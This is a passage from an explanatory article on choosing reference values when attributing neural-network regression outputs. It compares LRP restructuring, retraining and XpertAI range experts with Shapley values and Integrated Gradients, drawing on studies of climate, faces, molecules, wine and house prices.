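Explaining why a prediction is not higher than the reference value requires a different rule. For such cases in their age network, Letzgus and colleagues lowered the activations with negative weights by t and raised those with positive weights by t/4. They say this asymmetry lets the method explore activation patterns associated with higher ages, but they do not derive the factor of 4. A network with several outputs also needs a separate restructuring for each one, because ã depends on that output's weights.

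### One function, many networks

Restructuring works because LRP can explain the same function differently depending on how the network computes it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A common LRP rule assigns half of a product's relevance to each of its two factors. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, x₃ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ receives 12 instead. Yet in both networks, removing any one input lowers the output from 24 to 0.

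Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. They require implementation invariance, which means that networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet this requirement because they use only the function. To use either method with a new reference value, an analyst has to change the reference input or clip the function. With LRP, the analyst can also rewrite the network, but the explanation can depend on which rewriting they choose.

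Some ways of rewriting a network lead to absurd explanations. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests attribution methods on image classifiers in which parts of the picture have no connection to the output. The paper then adds neurons that respond to those parts but whose effects cancel in the next layer, so the function stays the same. With a rule that passes relevance only to positive contributions, such as α1β0, nearly all of the attribution moves to the parts that cannot affect the output.

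Flooding is also sensitive to how the network is written. Suppose we split the auction's level neuron into ten neurons that each compute a tenth of the sum of the bids. Each has an activation of 200, the same as the gap neuron, and the price is still 1,100. The flooding level falls to about 18, every active neuron keeps an equal amount, and the ten level neurons together account for 91% of the remaining 100. The scores under the α1β0 rule are 59 and 41, the same as scaling gives. The auction hasn't changed, but the coarse effect is now spread across ten smaller activations, so the cap no longer removes it.

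Researchers also rewrite networks for less controversial reasons. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* discusses canonization, which puts a network into a standard form before applying LRP, for example by merging two consecutive linear operations into one. This makes the explanation less dependent on incidental design choices. Restructuring instead uses that dependence to incorporate the user's question. An analyst can defend a particular rewriting only by showing that its scores agree with an independently obtained answer.

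### The benchmark

Letzgus and colleagues looked for such agreement in 2021, on five datasets small enough to compute exact Shapley values. In the first, the target is the largest of eight random numbers. The second is a linear problem in which only four of the eight features matter. The third is an artificial nonlinear problem named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. The other two contain real data, one on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and the other on house values in Boston, with 506 records.

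The network for each dataset had 256 hidden ReLU neurons and was trained on targets rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reference values were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the network's prediction for an all-zero input to its highest prediction. LRP used the γ-rule with γ = 2.5 in the first layer and the basic rule in the second. Retraining used all cases whose predictions were no more than 0.3 below the reference value.

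The researchers compared each method's scores with the Shapley values of the clipped function, max(0, f(x) − ỹ). They divided the mean squared difference by the error of random scores with the correct total, so an error of 1 is no better than guessing and 0 is perfect agreement. They repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows about half of their results.

| Dataset | Position of reference value | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
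|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Friedman | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The shift did far worse than scaling. Its error on the maximum dataset rose from 1.03 at the lowest reference value to 23 at the highest, and on the Friedman data it reached 47. As the reference value rises, the shift subtracts more from every feature, while the difference left to explain shrinks.

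Letzgus and colleagues report that, overall, restructuring had over 22% less error than scaling, and retraining had 17% less. A plain average over all fifteen combinations of dataset and reference value gives 22% and 15%. Restructuring's advantage over scaling ranged from about 15% on the maximum dataset to 34% on the Friedman data, and retraining's ranged from 3% on the Boston data to over 27% on the Friedman data.

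Retraining gave lower errors than restructuring in six of the fifteen combinations of dataset and reference value. These were the two lower reference values on the maximum and linear datasets, and the highest on the Friedman and diabetes data. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. On the Friedman data at the highest reference value, for example, the errors were 0.17 ± 0.11 for retraining and 0.20 ± 0.05 for restructuring. The difference was clearest on the Boston data, where restructuring had lower errors at all three reference values.

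Retraining and restructuring had lower average errors over the fifteen combinations (0.30 and 0.28) than scaling (0.35), but neither came close to the yardstick. Some of the remaining error may be unrelated to the reference value, since LRP and Shapley values can also differ with the old reference.

The researchers also tried networks with only 20 hidden neurons, and the advantage of restructuring over scaling grew. Their explanation is that a large network can spread a coarse effect over many neurons with small activations, which flooding then misclassifies as fine effects. The auction network with ten level neurons shows how this happens. The finding is awkward for a method meant for large networks. The researchers speculate that adding neurons gradually during training might keep coarse and fine effects separate.

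### What agreement with the yardstick proves

The clipped Shapley values are calculated from a reference input of all zeros, which is the average case because the researchers standardised the features. A user who wants to compare a Boston house with a particular house of the reference value, or with a group of such houses, would need different scores. A method could therefore match the clipped Shapley values perfectly and still give that user the wrong comparison.

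Clipping also creates interactions that the unclipped model does not have, which is why the clipped Shapley values in the house model gave the area and the garden equal scores. For any clipped linear model, Integrated Gradients from the old reference input only rescales the old scores. If the researchers had used Integrated Gradients as the benchmark, scaling could have had the lowest error on the linear dataset, provided that the original LRP scores were accurate. Scaling's error of 0.34 to 0.47 on that dataset is therefore partly due to the choice of Shapley values as the benchmark.

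The yardstick may also be biased towards flooding. In the auction, we can treat the three hidden neurons as the features and compute clipped Shapley values from their contributions of 1,000, 100 and 0. Neither of the first two contributions exceeds the reserve price alone, but together they exceed it by 100, so each of those two neurons gets 50. Flooding gives the same split. With ten level neurons, both methods give each active neuron a score of about 9. The two methods do not agree on every network, but these examples suggest that flooding treats the hidden neurons roughly as the yardstick treats the inputs.

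Clipping works only when the prediction is at or above the reference value, so Letzgus and colleagues left all other cases out of the benchmark. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the altered flooding rule, which is for reference values above the prediction. It also doesn't test networks too large for exact Shapley values, which are the networks the two methods are intended for. The researchers call the yardstick "putative" and propose experiments on whether explanations with a chosen reference value help users.

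Within these limits, the benchmark shows that LRP scores can be moved closer than scaling brings them to an independently defined explanation that takes a lot of computation to produce. Restructuring does this with little extra computation. Based on these results, Letzgus and colleagues recommend restructuring wherever the network's top layers allow it, and retraining otherwise.

### Building the reference in from the start

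Later work by the same group relied more on training than on the flooding rule. *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (Letzgus, 2024) presents *XpertAI* as an extension of both methods. XpertAI adds range experts, each of which passes on only one interval of the output, and trains new top layers when the user wants to explain them with LRP. Letzgus and colleagues mention formally equivalent networks, the idea behind restructuring, only as an option for future versions. They also suggest a hybrid that explains the top layers by perturbing activations and the lower layers by LRP. This would avoid training new layers, but when the level neuron in the auction is split into ten, clipped Shapley values for the hidden neurons would fail in the same way as flooding.

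Other researchers have avoided the problem by choosing a suitable output before training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies LRP to networks that control simulated muscles. Their output is the change in a muscle's activation, between −1 and 1, so zero leaves the activation as it is. The paper cites Letzgus and colleagues' argument that the reference should be stated, and uses zero as its reference, so the network doesn't need to be modified.

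A constant in the last layer can also serve as the reference if it is present during training. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, used networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan, with the output bias fixed at the mean age in the dataset. The rest of the network learns how far each person's age is above or below that mean. Positive LRP scores therefore indicate evidence for an above-average age, and negative scores indicate evidence for a below-average one. Changing the bias to 40 after training would not produce an explanation against 40, because the neurons would still represent deviations from the mean.

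Although this made the networks compare each age with the mean age, LRP still compared each voxel (three-dimensional pixel) with black, which has an intensity of zero. This caused a problem when Hofmann and colleagues tested whether their networks used perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that become more common with age. On one type of scan, these spaces are expected to have an intensity of zero, so their LRP scores would also be zero whatever the network had learned. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the marked regions enlarged by one or two voxels to capture the scores at the edges.

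## Can an explanation be split by ranges of the output?

An analyst who retrains or restructures a network has to do so again for every new reference value. But the owner of a 320,000-dollar house may want to compare it with houses at 310,000, 250,000 and 100,000. Letzgus and colleagues designed XpertAI for such cases. It splits the output into ranges and attributes each range to the inputs separately. The user then adds up the attributions for the ranges that the question covers.

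For a prediction y and slices of width τ, slice number m is

zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

The slices fill from the bottom, like a thermometer. If y = 60 and τ = 10, the six slices from 0–10 to 50–60 are full, each with a value of 10, and all higher slices are empty. If y = 57, the slice from 50 to 60 has a value of 7. The slices add up to y as long as y is not negative, which an analyst can ensure by adding a constant to all outputs. A range expert is the component that computes one slice. Range experts come after the model's output, and they don't change its predictions because they add up to the original output.

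### Questions as sums of slices

Attributing every slice to the inputs produces a table with one score Rᵢₘ for each feature i and slice m. The user's question is a weighted sum of slices:

q = Σ wₘzₘ

Suppose the prediction is 60. To ask "why above 50?", the user gives every slice above 50 a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The weighted sum is 10, the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50. To ask "why above 20?", the user also gives the slices from 20 to 50 a weight of 1, which makes the sum 40. If the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, as it is for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the user can answer both questions from the same table of scores.

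Summing all slices above a reference value ỹ gives the clipped function from the auction example. Let ỹ = Mτ, so that the reference value lies on the edge of a slice. If y is at or below ỹ, every slice from number M upwards is empty. If y is higher, these slices cover exactly the stretch from ỹ to y. In both cases

z_M + z_{M+1} + … = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

With Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, XpertAI therefore gives the same scores as clipping. It attributes the 100 above the reserve price to bidder 1, but it has the same bias that clipping had in the house model.

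The weights don't have to be 0 or 1. For the question about 60 and 50, Letzgus and colleagues suggest a query that follows an S-shaped curve centred on 50, so that slices near 50 count most. If the four slices between 30 and 70 have weights of ½, 1, 1 and ½, the query for a prediction of 60 equals 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, which is no longer the difference between the prediction and the reference value. In their benchmarks, they used a weight of 1 for all slices between the two values and 0 elsewhere.

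The scores for any query are complete as long as the scores for each slice are. If Σᵢ Rᵢₘ = zₘ for every slice, then

Σᵢ Σₘ wₘRᵢₘ = Σₘ wₘ Σᵢ Rᵢₘ = Σₘ wₘzₘ = q

because the order of adding does not matter. Letzgus and colleagues call this property conservation. It assumes that every slice is empty at the reference input. The all-zero house, with its predicted price of 50, already fills part of the lowest slice, and no feature gets credit for that part.

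### What the score of a slice means

We know the answer for the house model, so we can use it to see what slicing does. The table divides the price of 320 (in thousands of dollars) into slices of 80, using the all-zero input as the reference.

| Slice | Total to explain | Area (Shapley) | Garden (Shapley) | Area (Integrated Gradients) | Garden (Integrated Gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
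| 80–160 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 71.1 | 8.9 |
| 160–240 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 71.1 | 8.9 |
| 240–320 | 80 | 65 | 15 | 71.1 | 8.9 |
| All | 270 | 240 | 30 | 240 | 30 |

A garden adds 30 to the price of every house in this model, but the Shapley values credit it only at the bottom and the top of the price range. The garden moves the price from 50 to 80 when it switches first and from 290 to 320 when it switches last, so it never moves the price through the middle slices. A reader could easily conclude that gardens make no difference to mid-priced houses.

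Integrated Gradients avoids this error. For each slice, it adds up the slopes only along the part of the straight line where the output is within that slice. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, so the ratio between the features stays at 8 to 1. If the ratio changes between slices, the model must be nonlinear along the line.

Letzgus and colleagues present XpertAI as an alternative to searching for reference inputs. With Integrated Gradients, though, slicing the output still determines a reference input. If the output crosses ỹ only once on the way from the old reference input to x, the scores for everything above ỹ are exactly those of ordinary Integrated Gradients starting at the crossing point. For a reference value of 310, that point is a house of about 115.6 m² with 96% of a garden. This house follows from the all-zero input at the other end of the line, not from a choice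 by the user.

### Why LRP needs a surrogate

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients work with range experts without modification. LRP does not, because it starts at the output and works backwards. Every slice is a function of the single number y, so LRP has to pass each slice's relevance back through y, and from there it divides the relevance among the inputs in the same proportions for every slice. For a prediction of 60, each of the six slices would get one sixth of the original explanation, which is the same as scaling.

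Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a replacement for the top of the network that computes each slice directly from the hidden activations. For slice m, the surrogate produces a number sₘ, which a fixed final step limits to the range from 0 to τ. Training minimises the following loss, summed over all slices:

| True value of the slice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Empty (zₘ = 0) | max(0, sₘ) |
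| Partly full | the absolute difference between sₘ and zₘ |
| Full (zₘ = τ) | max(0, τ − sₘ) |

For the slice from 50 to 60, if the original prediction is 54, the surrogate should output 4, and an output of 6 gives a loss of 2. If the original prediction is 75, which is above the slice, the surrogate should output at least 10, so an output of 14 gives no loss but an output of 7 gives a loss of 3. The surrogate has to be precise only inside its slice, and elsewhere it just has to be on the correct side. It can therefore specialise in the features that matter within that range. Retraining, in contrast, ignores all cases outside the chosen band, so nothing keeps the new network on the correct side there.

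The precautions for retraining also apply here, including freezing the output bias and training on randomly switched-off activations. How much of the network needs replacing depends on the task. On some small datasets, a single linear layer without a bias was enough. For images of digits, the researchers kept the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and retrained the three layers above them, starting from their original weights.

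### Handwritten digits

Letzgus and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew roughly what each range of the output meant. They took images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 6 and arranged them along a line using t-SNE, a technique that places similar images close together. The model had to predict each image's position on the line, from 0 to 1. The 4s were in the lowest third, the 5s in the middle and the 6s at the top, and within each third the images were sorted by how far the digit was tilted.

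The researchers trained a network on these numbers and used three range experts, one for each digit. The lowest expert's attributions looked much like the ordinary ones, as expected, since both compare with an output of zero. The attributions of the two higher experts were mainly about tilt. A tilt to the right lowered the output, and this effect was hard to see in the ordinary explanations. A user who asks why a 6 has an output of 0.9 rather than 0.7 needs to know about the tilt, because both values belong to 6s.

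In a further check with six slices, the researchers subtracted the attributions of the lower slices from the ordinary explanation, then set pixels to zero, starting with the highest remaining scores. If the subtraction had worked, these scores would identify the evidence for values above the reference, and removing that evidence would lower the output to the reference value but not much further. The output did level off near the reference values.

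### Good wine and excellent wine

For the wine study, Letzgus and colleagues used about 1,700 Spanish red wines. A small network predicted each wine's average rating by thousands of tasters from eight features: price, year, body, acidity, grape, region, winery and wine name. The researchers defined wines in the top 10% of the model's output range as good and those in the top 1.5% as excellent. They explained the excellent ones with Integrated Gradients and three slices.

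Without slices, price was by far the most important feature. It also dominated the lowest slice, which separates poor wines from average ones. It mattered much less in the middle slice and contributed almost nothing in the top slice, where the other features together counted for much more. Since these are Integrated Gradients scores, they mean that along the line to an excellent wine, the predicted rating at first rises steeply with price, then becomes almost flat.

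Based on this result, the researchers advise avoiding cheap bottles to get a decent wine, but asking a wine seller to find an excellent one. The model may not be accurate enough to support the advice about excellent wines. Its R² was about 0.7, which by the earlier formula corresponds to about 0.9 bits, or fewer than two distinguishable levels of quality. Separating good wines from excellent ones requires more precision than that, so the explanation for the top range describes how the model rates wines and may reveal little about the wines themselves.

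### A turbine with known losses

The wind turbine study is the best test of whether the amounts are right, because the researchers added the power losses to the data themselves. A turbine produces less power when its rotor does not face the wind, a fault called yaw misalignment. Letzgus and colleagues used two years of ten-minute average measurements from a 2-megawatt turbine on the Iberian peninsula and added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees. Below the wind speed at which the turbine reaches full power, they multiplied its output by the cube of the cosine of the angle. This removes about 1% of the power at 5 degrees and about 10% at 15 degrees.

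They then trained a network to predict the power from the weather and the misalignment, with a typical error of just under 36 kilowatts. They compared the score for misalignment with the true loss. Ordinary LRP systematically overstated the losses because its scores included effects from outside the turbine's current operating range. Using five range experts, one for each operating region, brought the scores much closer to the true losses on average. Letzgus also applied attributions with a chosen reference to turbine monitoring in the 2024 thesis.

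For an operator who suspects misalignment, the natural reference input is the same turbine in the same weather with an angle of zero. Only one feature then differs between x and x̃, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole difference in predicted power to the misalignment. The operator can find this difference more simply by running the model twice. The study shows that slices can correct LRP, but it doesn't show that this problem requires slices or LRP.

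### The area between the curves

For most datasets nobody knows the correct scores, so Letzgus and colleagues used a test that needs only the model. Hama, Mase and Owen adapted this test from image classification in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022). In the image version, researchers delete pixels in order of importance and see how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. A predicted price doesn't usually fall to zero when features change, so Hama and colleagues measure how far the prediction departs from a straight line.

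The test starts from one input and switches its features one at a time to their values in another, beginning with the feature that should raise the output most according to the explanation. If f₀, f₁, …, fₙ are the outputs along the way, the area between the curves is

ABC = Σⱼ (fⱼ − ℓⱼ), with ℓⱼ = f₀ + (j/n)·(fₙ − f₀)

where ℓⱼ is the height of the straight line from the first output to the last. This is the insertion version. The deletion version begins with the feature that should lower the output most, and measures the area below the line. In both, a larger area means a better order.

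The explanation that compares the neighbour's house, at 310, with the owner's, at 320, gives +30 to the garden and −20 to the area. Switching the garden first takes the price from 310 to 340 and then to 320. The line is at 315 at the middle step, so the insertion area is 25. Switching the area first takes the price down to 290, so the deletion area is also 25. The explanation against an all-zero house ranks the area first, with 240 for the area and 30 for the garden, and gets −25 for both insertion and deletion. XpertAI with Integrated Gradients from the all-zero house gives the area 8.9 and the garden 1.1, so it also gets −25 for both.

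An experiment by Hama and colleagues shows how strongly the reference affects this test. They trained a network to predict the mass produced in particle collisions at CERN from 16 measurements and tested it on 2,000 collisions with three choices of second input. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients used the second input as their reference, but Input×Gradient could not. The table gives the mean insertion areas in gigaelectronvolts.

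| Second input | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar collision with a very different mass | 18.5 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| A random collision | 30.4 | 28.4 | 14.7 |
| The average of every feature | 23.5 | 21.5 | 21.6 |

Input×Gradient did far worse than the other methods against real collisions but matched Integrated Gradients against the average. The researchers had standardised the features, so the average was an all-zero input, which Input×Gradient implicitly uses as its reference. Its scores were much more useful when the test used the same reference.

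The test has several weaknesses. It uses only the order of the features, so scores of +30 and −20 do as well as +3,000 and −2. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to know how many dollars the garden added. When features interact, the average area for a random order can be above or below zero, though Hama and colleagues prove that the insertion and deletion areas together average zero. They also prove that ranking features by their Shapley values does not always give the largest area. The test also evaluates the model on mixtures of two inputs, which may be unrealistic. One pair of collisions had an insertion area of over 150 gigaelectronvolts, although no mass in the data exceeded 110, because the network gave an extreme output for such a mixture.

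### Gains on five datasets

Letzgus and colleagues ran the test on five datasets, with three slices each, and explained only predictions in the top slice. For the second input, they drew real cases whose outputs were at the reference value. They added the insertion and deletion areas and divided the sum by the distance between the two inputs. The table shows how much larger the area was with XpertAI than with the same method on its own.

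| Dataset | Gain for LRP | Gain for Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.7% | 7.2% |
| Wine | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Friedman | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| California house prices | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Diabetes | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Letzgus and colleagues attribute the larger gains for LRP to the surrogate letting it take a chosen reference into account, which ordinary LRP cannot do. Integrated Gradients already used the average input as its reference, so it had less room to improve. This explanation fits the first three datasets, but Integrated Gradients gained more on the other two.

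The percentages also don't show how much the two methods differed. In a separate experiment on the digits, the researchers chose pairs of images within the same slice and varied the number of slices.

| Number of slices | LRP alone | LRP with XpertAI | Integrated Gradients alone | Integrated Gradients with XpertAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
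| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

In every row, Integrated Gradients without slices did better than LRP with slices. On this task, switching to Integrated Gradients would have helped an LRP user more than adding range experts, though it requires many more gradient computations per image.

The benchmark leaves out an obvious competitor, Integrated Gradients with real cases at the reference value as its reference inputs. The researchers already had such cases for the test, and the collision experiment suggests that this method would have been hard to beat.

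XpertAI won the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, according to *XAI 2025*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin. No other group appears to have published a test of it. Higgs, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating explainable AI Methods for geoscientific regression*, discuss how to develop methods better suited to regression, but their conference abstract does not mention range experts.

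### How many slices?

Letzgus and colleagues recommend at least one slice for every range in which the model behaves differently. Analysts may know these ranges in advance, such as a turbine's operating regions, or they can plot the hidden activations against the output and look for changes. The boundaries don't have to be exact. Five equal slices improved the LRP scores more than three slices that matched the three digits, even though the five cut across the digits.

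Wide slices limit the questions a user can ask. With slices of 10, a user might ask "why above 55?", but 55 falls in the middle of a slice. Giving that slice a weight of ½ produces the right total, but it assumes that the same features account for its lower and upper halves. Narrow slices solve this problem, but if a slice is narrower than the model's typical error, its scores may explain a difference that doesn't exist in the world. For LRP, each narrow slice also gives the surrogate fewer cases to learn the details from.

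A surrogate can also produce scores that don't add up to the original prediction. If it outputs 9 for a slice whose true value is 10, complete scores add up to 9. An analyst can detect this error by adding up the surrogate's outputs for all the slices and comparing the sum with the original prediction. A surrogate that gets the total right by using different features from the original model is harder to detect.

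### Asking why a prediction is not higher

Like clipping, slices cannot directly explain why a prediction is not higher. If the model predicts 60, the two slices between 60 and 80 are empty. To explain why the prediction is not 80, the analyst again has to choose a reference input with an output of 80, for which both slices are full. With Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, the feature scores for these two slices then add up to −20.

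## How much do findings change with the reference in real applications?

Few researchers have explained the same prediction against several references, and most of them showed their results as pictures. The climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues comes closest to a clean comparison, because they changed only the reference.

### One year's temperature against four references

The data come from 80 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. The runs follow historical conditions until 2014 and a climate change scenario after that. Natural fluctuations unfold differently in each run, so averaging the runs leaves mainly the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. The network is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. It receives a 10,512-pixel map of one year's temperatures from a single run and estimates the global mean temperature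 for that year averaged over all the runs. To be accurate, it has to filter out the natural fluctuations in the map. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs and tested it on the other 10, which gave the mean error of 0.068°C mentioned earlier.

They used Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP to explain a single prediction, 15.4°C for the 2022 map of the 80th run. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by computing them for small parts of a network and passing them backwards. All the references except the all-zero map come from the same run as the 2022 map.

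| Compared with | Output there | Difference | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | The belt from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

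The scale has to change because the scores add up to a different total for each reference, but the pattern changes too. The Himalayas are among the most important regions in the comparison with 1850–1880 but matter little in the one with the zero map. Many parts of the deep tropics stand out only in the comparison with the zero map.

The linear formula explains most of this. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as nearly linear, so each score is roughly a fixed weight times the temperature difference from the reference at that place. Suppose a tropical region has a weight of 0.01 and a mountain region 0.1. If their temperatures are 28°C and 0.5°C, their scores against the zero map are 0.28 and 0.05. If they have warmed by 1°C and 1.5°C since the nineteenth century, their scores against that period are 0.01 and 0.15. The order reverses even though the weights are the same. A scientist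 who saw only the first explanation would conclude that the network hardly uses the mountains.

Regions with a large temperature difference but a small score can also show what the network learned to ignore. The high latitudes warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but contributed almost nothing to the difference in the prediction. The researchers suggest that natural fluctuations there are so large that the network learned not to rely on these regions. Similarly, the 2025 map has a strong pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural cycle in Pacific temperatures, but neither method highlighted it. The network appears to have learned not to treat this cycle as a sign of the underlying warming. This is hard to see with the zero map as the reference, because multiplying even a small weight by a tropical temperature of 25°C or more gives a sizeable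 score.

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. However, Higgs and colleagues note that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only for additive models, in which the effect of one feature does not depend on the others. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to their simple network and task, so it may not hold for larger networks with strong interactions.

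The study is also limited to one map from one run, and the researchers compared the explanations by eye instead of measuring how much they differ. They did not test their hypothesis about the high latitudes. Two of the references are averages over about 30 years, which largely cancel out natural fluctuations, but 2022 is a single year. Some of the scores against those averages may reflect that year's weather instead of long-term warming.

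### Faces compared with three ages

Letzgus and colleagues varied the reference value for a network that estimates age from photographs. They took an image network already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on about 20,000 faces, with young people overrepresented. They then restructured its last layers for reference ages of 10, 40 and 80, and used LRP to explain the predictions for three people aged 1, 50 and 96.

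The 96-year-old's heatmap narrows from the whole face to the area around the eyes as the reference rises from 10 to 80. The one-year-old's heatmap changes in the opposite direction. Against a reference of 10, the network relies mainly on the area around the eyes to predict a younger age. As the reference rises, the heatmaps become less specific, but the child's hat gains importance. The researchers suggest that the network may have mistaken the hat for white hair and associated it with a higher age.

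If they are right, a fault that was hidden with the nearest reference became visible with the more distant ones. Hair colour does little to explain why the child looks younger than 10, so the hat hardly matters to that explanation. Letzgus and colleagues write that a close reference is often more interesting, but that distant ones might be useful in certain cases. Searching for faults may be one such case. The researchers report no test of the hat itself, such as editing it out of the photograph and running the network again.

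The heatmap can't fully support their interpretation of the third face, a 50-year-old compared against a reference of 40. They conclude that none of the face's features is unusual for that age group because it has no strongly positive or negative scores. But the scores add up to roughly the predicted age minus 40. If the network predicted an age close to 40, the total would be small for any face, including one with unusual features that cancel each other out.

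Restructuring caps the activations of the last hidden layer, and this cap falls as the reference value approaches the prediction from below. The neurons that respond most strongly to the 96-year-old's face therefore lose the most influence, which shifts the explanation from the whole face to the eyes. The calculation uses no photographs of 40-year-olds or 80-year-olds, so this shift does not show that the eyes distinguish this person from actual 80-year-olds. One way to check would be to use Integrated Gradients with photographs of 80-year-olds as references.

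When the reference was above the prediction, the researchers used their altered flooding rule. If the network's predictions were close to the true ages, they used this rule for all three of the child's heatmaps, so the finding about the hat depends on the rule and its factor of 4, which they did not derive.

The evidence is nine heatmaps of three people, whom the researchers selected because their ages were close to the reference ages. The scores are in years, but the study doesn't report how many years the eyes or the hat contributed. It also doesn't show how often the same pattern appears across the thousands of other faces.

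### Bonds in a molecule

The molecule study, from the same paper, is easier to judge because chemists know roughly what a good explanation should contain. The network, SchNet, treats a molecule as a graph of atoms and predicts the energy needed to separate them all. A version of LRP for such networks divides this energy among the atoms and the bonds between them. Chemists expect most of the energy to be in the bonds, and more in a double bond than in a single one.

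Letzgus and colleagues first explained the energy using zero as the reference value. For paracetamol, atoms received much of the energy, and different kinds of bond were hard to tell apart. They then calculated a typical energy per atom from molecules that have only single bonds, and retrained the network with that value as the reference. In the new explanation, paracetamol's double bond and aromatic ring had large scores, and its single bonds had small ones.

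When the scores were averaged over 100 randomly chosen molecules, the explanations against zero already had the expected order, with stronger bonds receiving more energy. But the atoms' scores were even larger and obscured the differences between bonds. The relationship was therefore already present in the first explanation, and the new reference made it easier to see in a single molecule by removing a large common amount.

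The choice of reference also helps explain the small scores for single bonds. The reference is a typical energy from single-bonded molecules, so it already includes what single bonds usually contribute, and the scores mostly reflect what other bonds add. That suits a chemist who wants to know what makes a molecule more stable than a single-bonded one, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the whole energy is stored, because single bonds would seem to hold almost none.

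In the stretched-bond experiment described earlier, the scores around the bond fell sharply after the stretch when the reference was the typical energy, and some became negative. When the reference was zero, the heatmaps before and after the stretch looked almost the same.

One reason is that the effect is small compared with the total energy. Breaking a typical single bond takes roughly 3 to 5 electronvolts, and a molecule like this one, with 16 atoms, has at least 15 bonds. The total energy is therefore tens of electronvolts, while the first network predicted a change of only 1.45 electronvolts. Such a change is hard to see on a colour scale that has to cover the total.

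The other reason is that the retrained network predicted a change about 70% larger (2.46 electronvolts), so its heatmaps had a larger difference to show. The experiment changed both the reference and the model, so we can't tell how much each contributed. To separate them, one could train a second network with zero as its reference and compare its heatmaps with the first network's. One could also subtract the scores for the relaxed molecule from those for the stretched one within each network. This would remove most of the common amount and might make the stretched bond visible even in the explanation against zero.

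### House prices near Seattle

Unlike the pictures, a study of house prices gives numbers. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) used sales in King County, Washington, the area around Seattle. Chau and Burden work for the property company Zillow, where Xu was an intern. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and tested it on sales from December 2023. Half of its predictions were within 10.6% of the selling price.

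One proposal is to explain a predicted price by comparing the home with one similar home, as estate agents do when they value a property. In one example, the size of a 1,360-square-foot (126 m²) home had a Shapley value of −$97,000 against a sample of 100 homes from the training data, but −$27,000 against a comparable home that was 430 square feet larger. The model and the rule for replacing missing features were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reference.

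A third explanation attributed −316,000 dollars to the same home's size. It also used the training data as the reference, but replaced missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones. Small homes tend to have fewer bedrooms, for example, so knowing the size changes what we expect of the other features, and size can receive credit for their effects. The gap between −97,000 and −316,000 therefore comes more from how the method fills in missing features than from which homes it uses as the reference.

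Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of the reference. They took 500 pairs of homes, subtracted the score for size in one home from the score in the other, and divided the result by the difference in size. In a linear model, this gives the price of a square foot whatever the reference is, because the reference cancels. When the reference was a single home, they divided the score for size directly by the difference in size. The table shows the mean for the versions that take missing features straight from the reference.

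| Reference | Mean effect of one square foot |
|---|---|
| All features zero | $95 |
| A typical value for every feature | $149 |
| 100 homes from the training data | $172 |
| 10 cluster centres that summarise the training data | $260 |
| One random home | $191 |
| One comparable home | $189 |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, so the effect of the reference did not cancel out. In a random forest, the effect of size can depend on a home's other features, and the reference determines which values of those features the method combines with each size.

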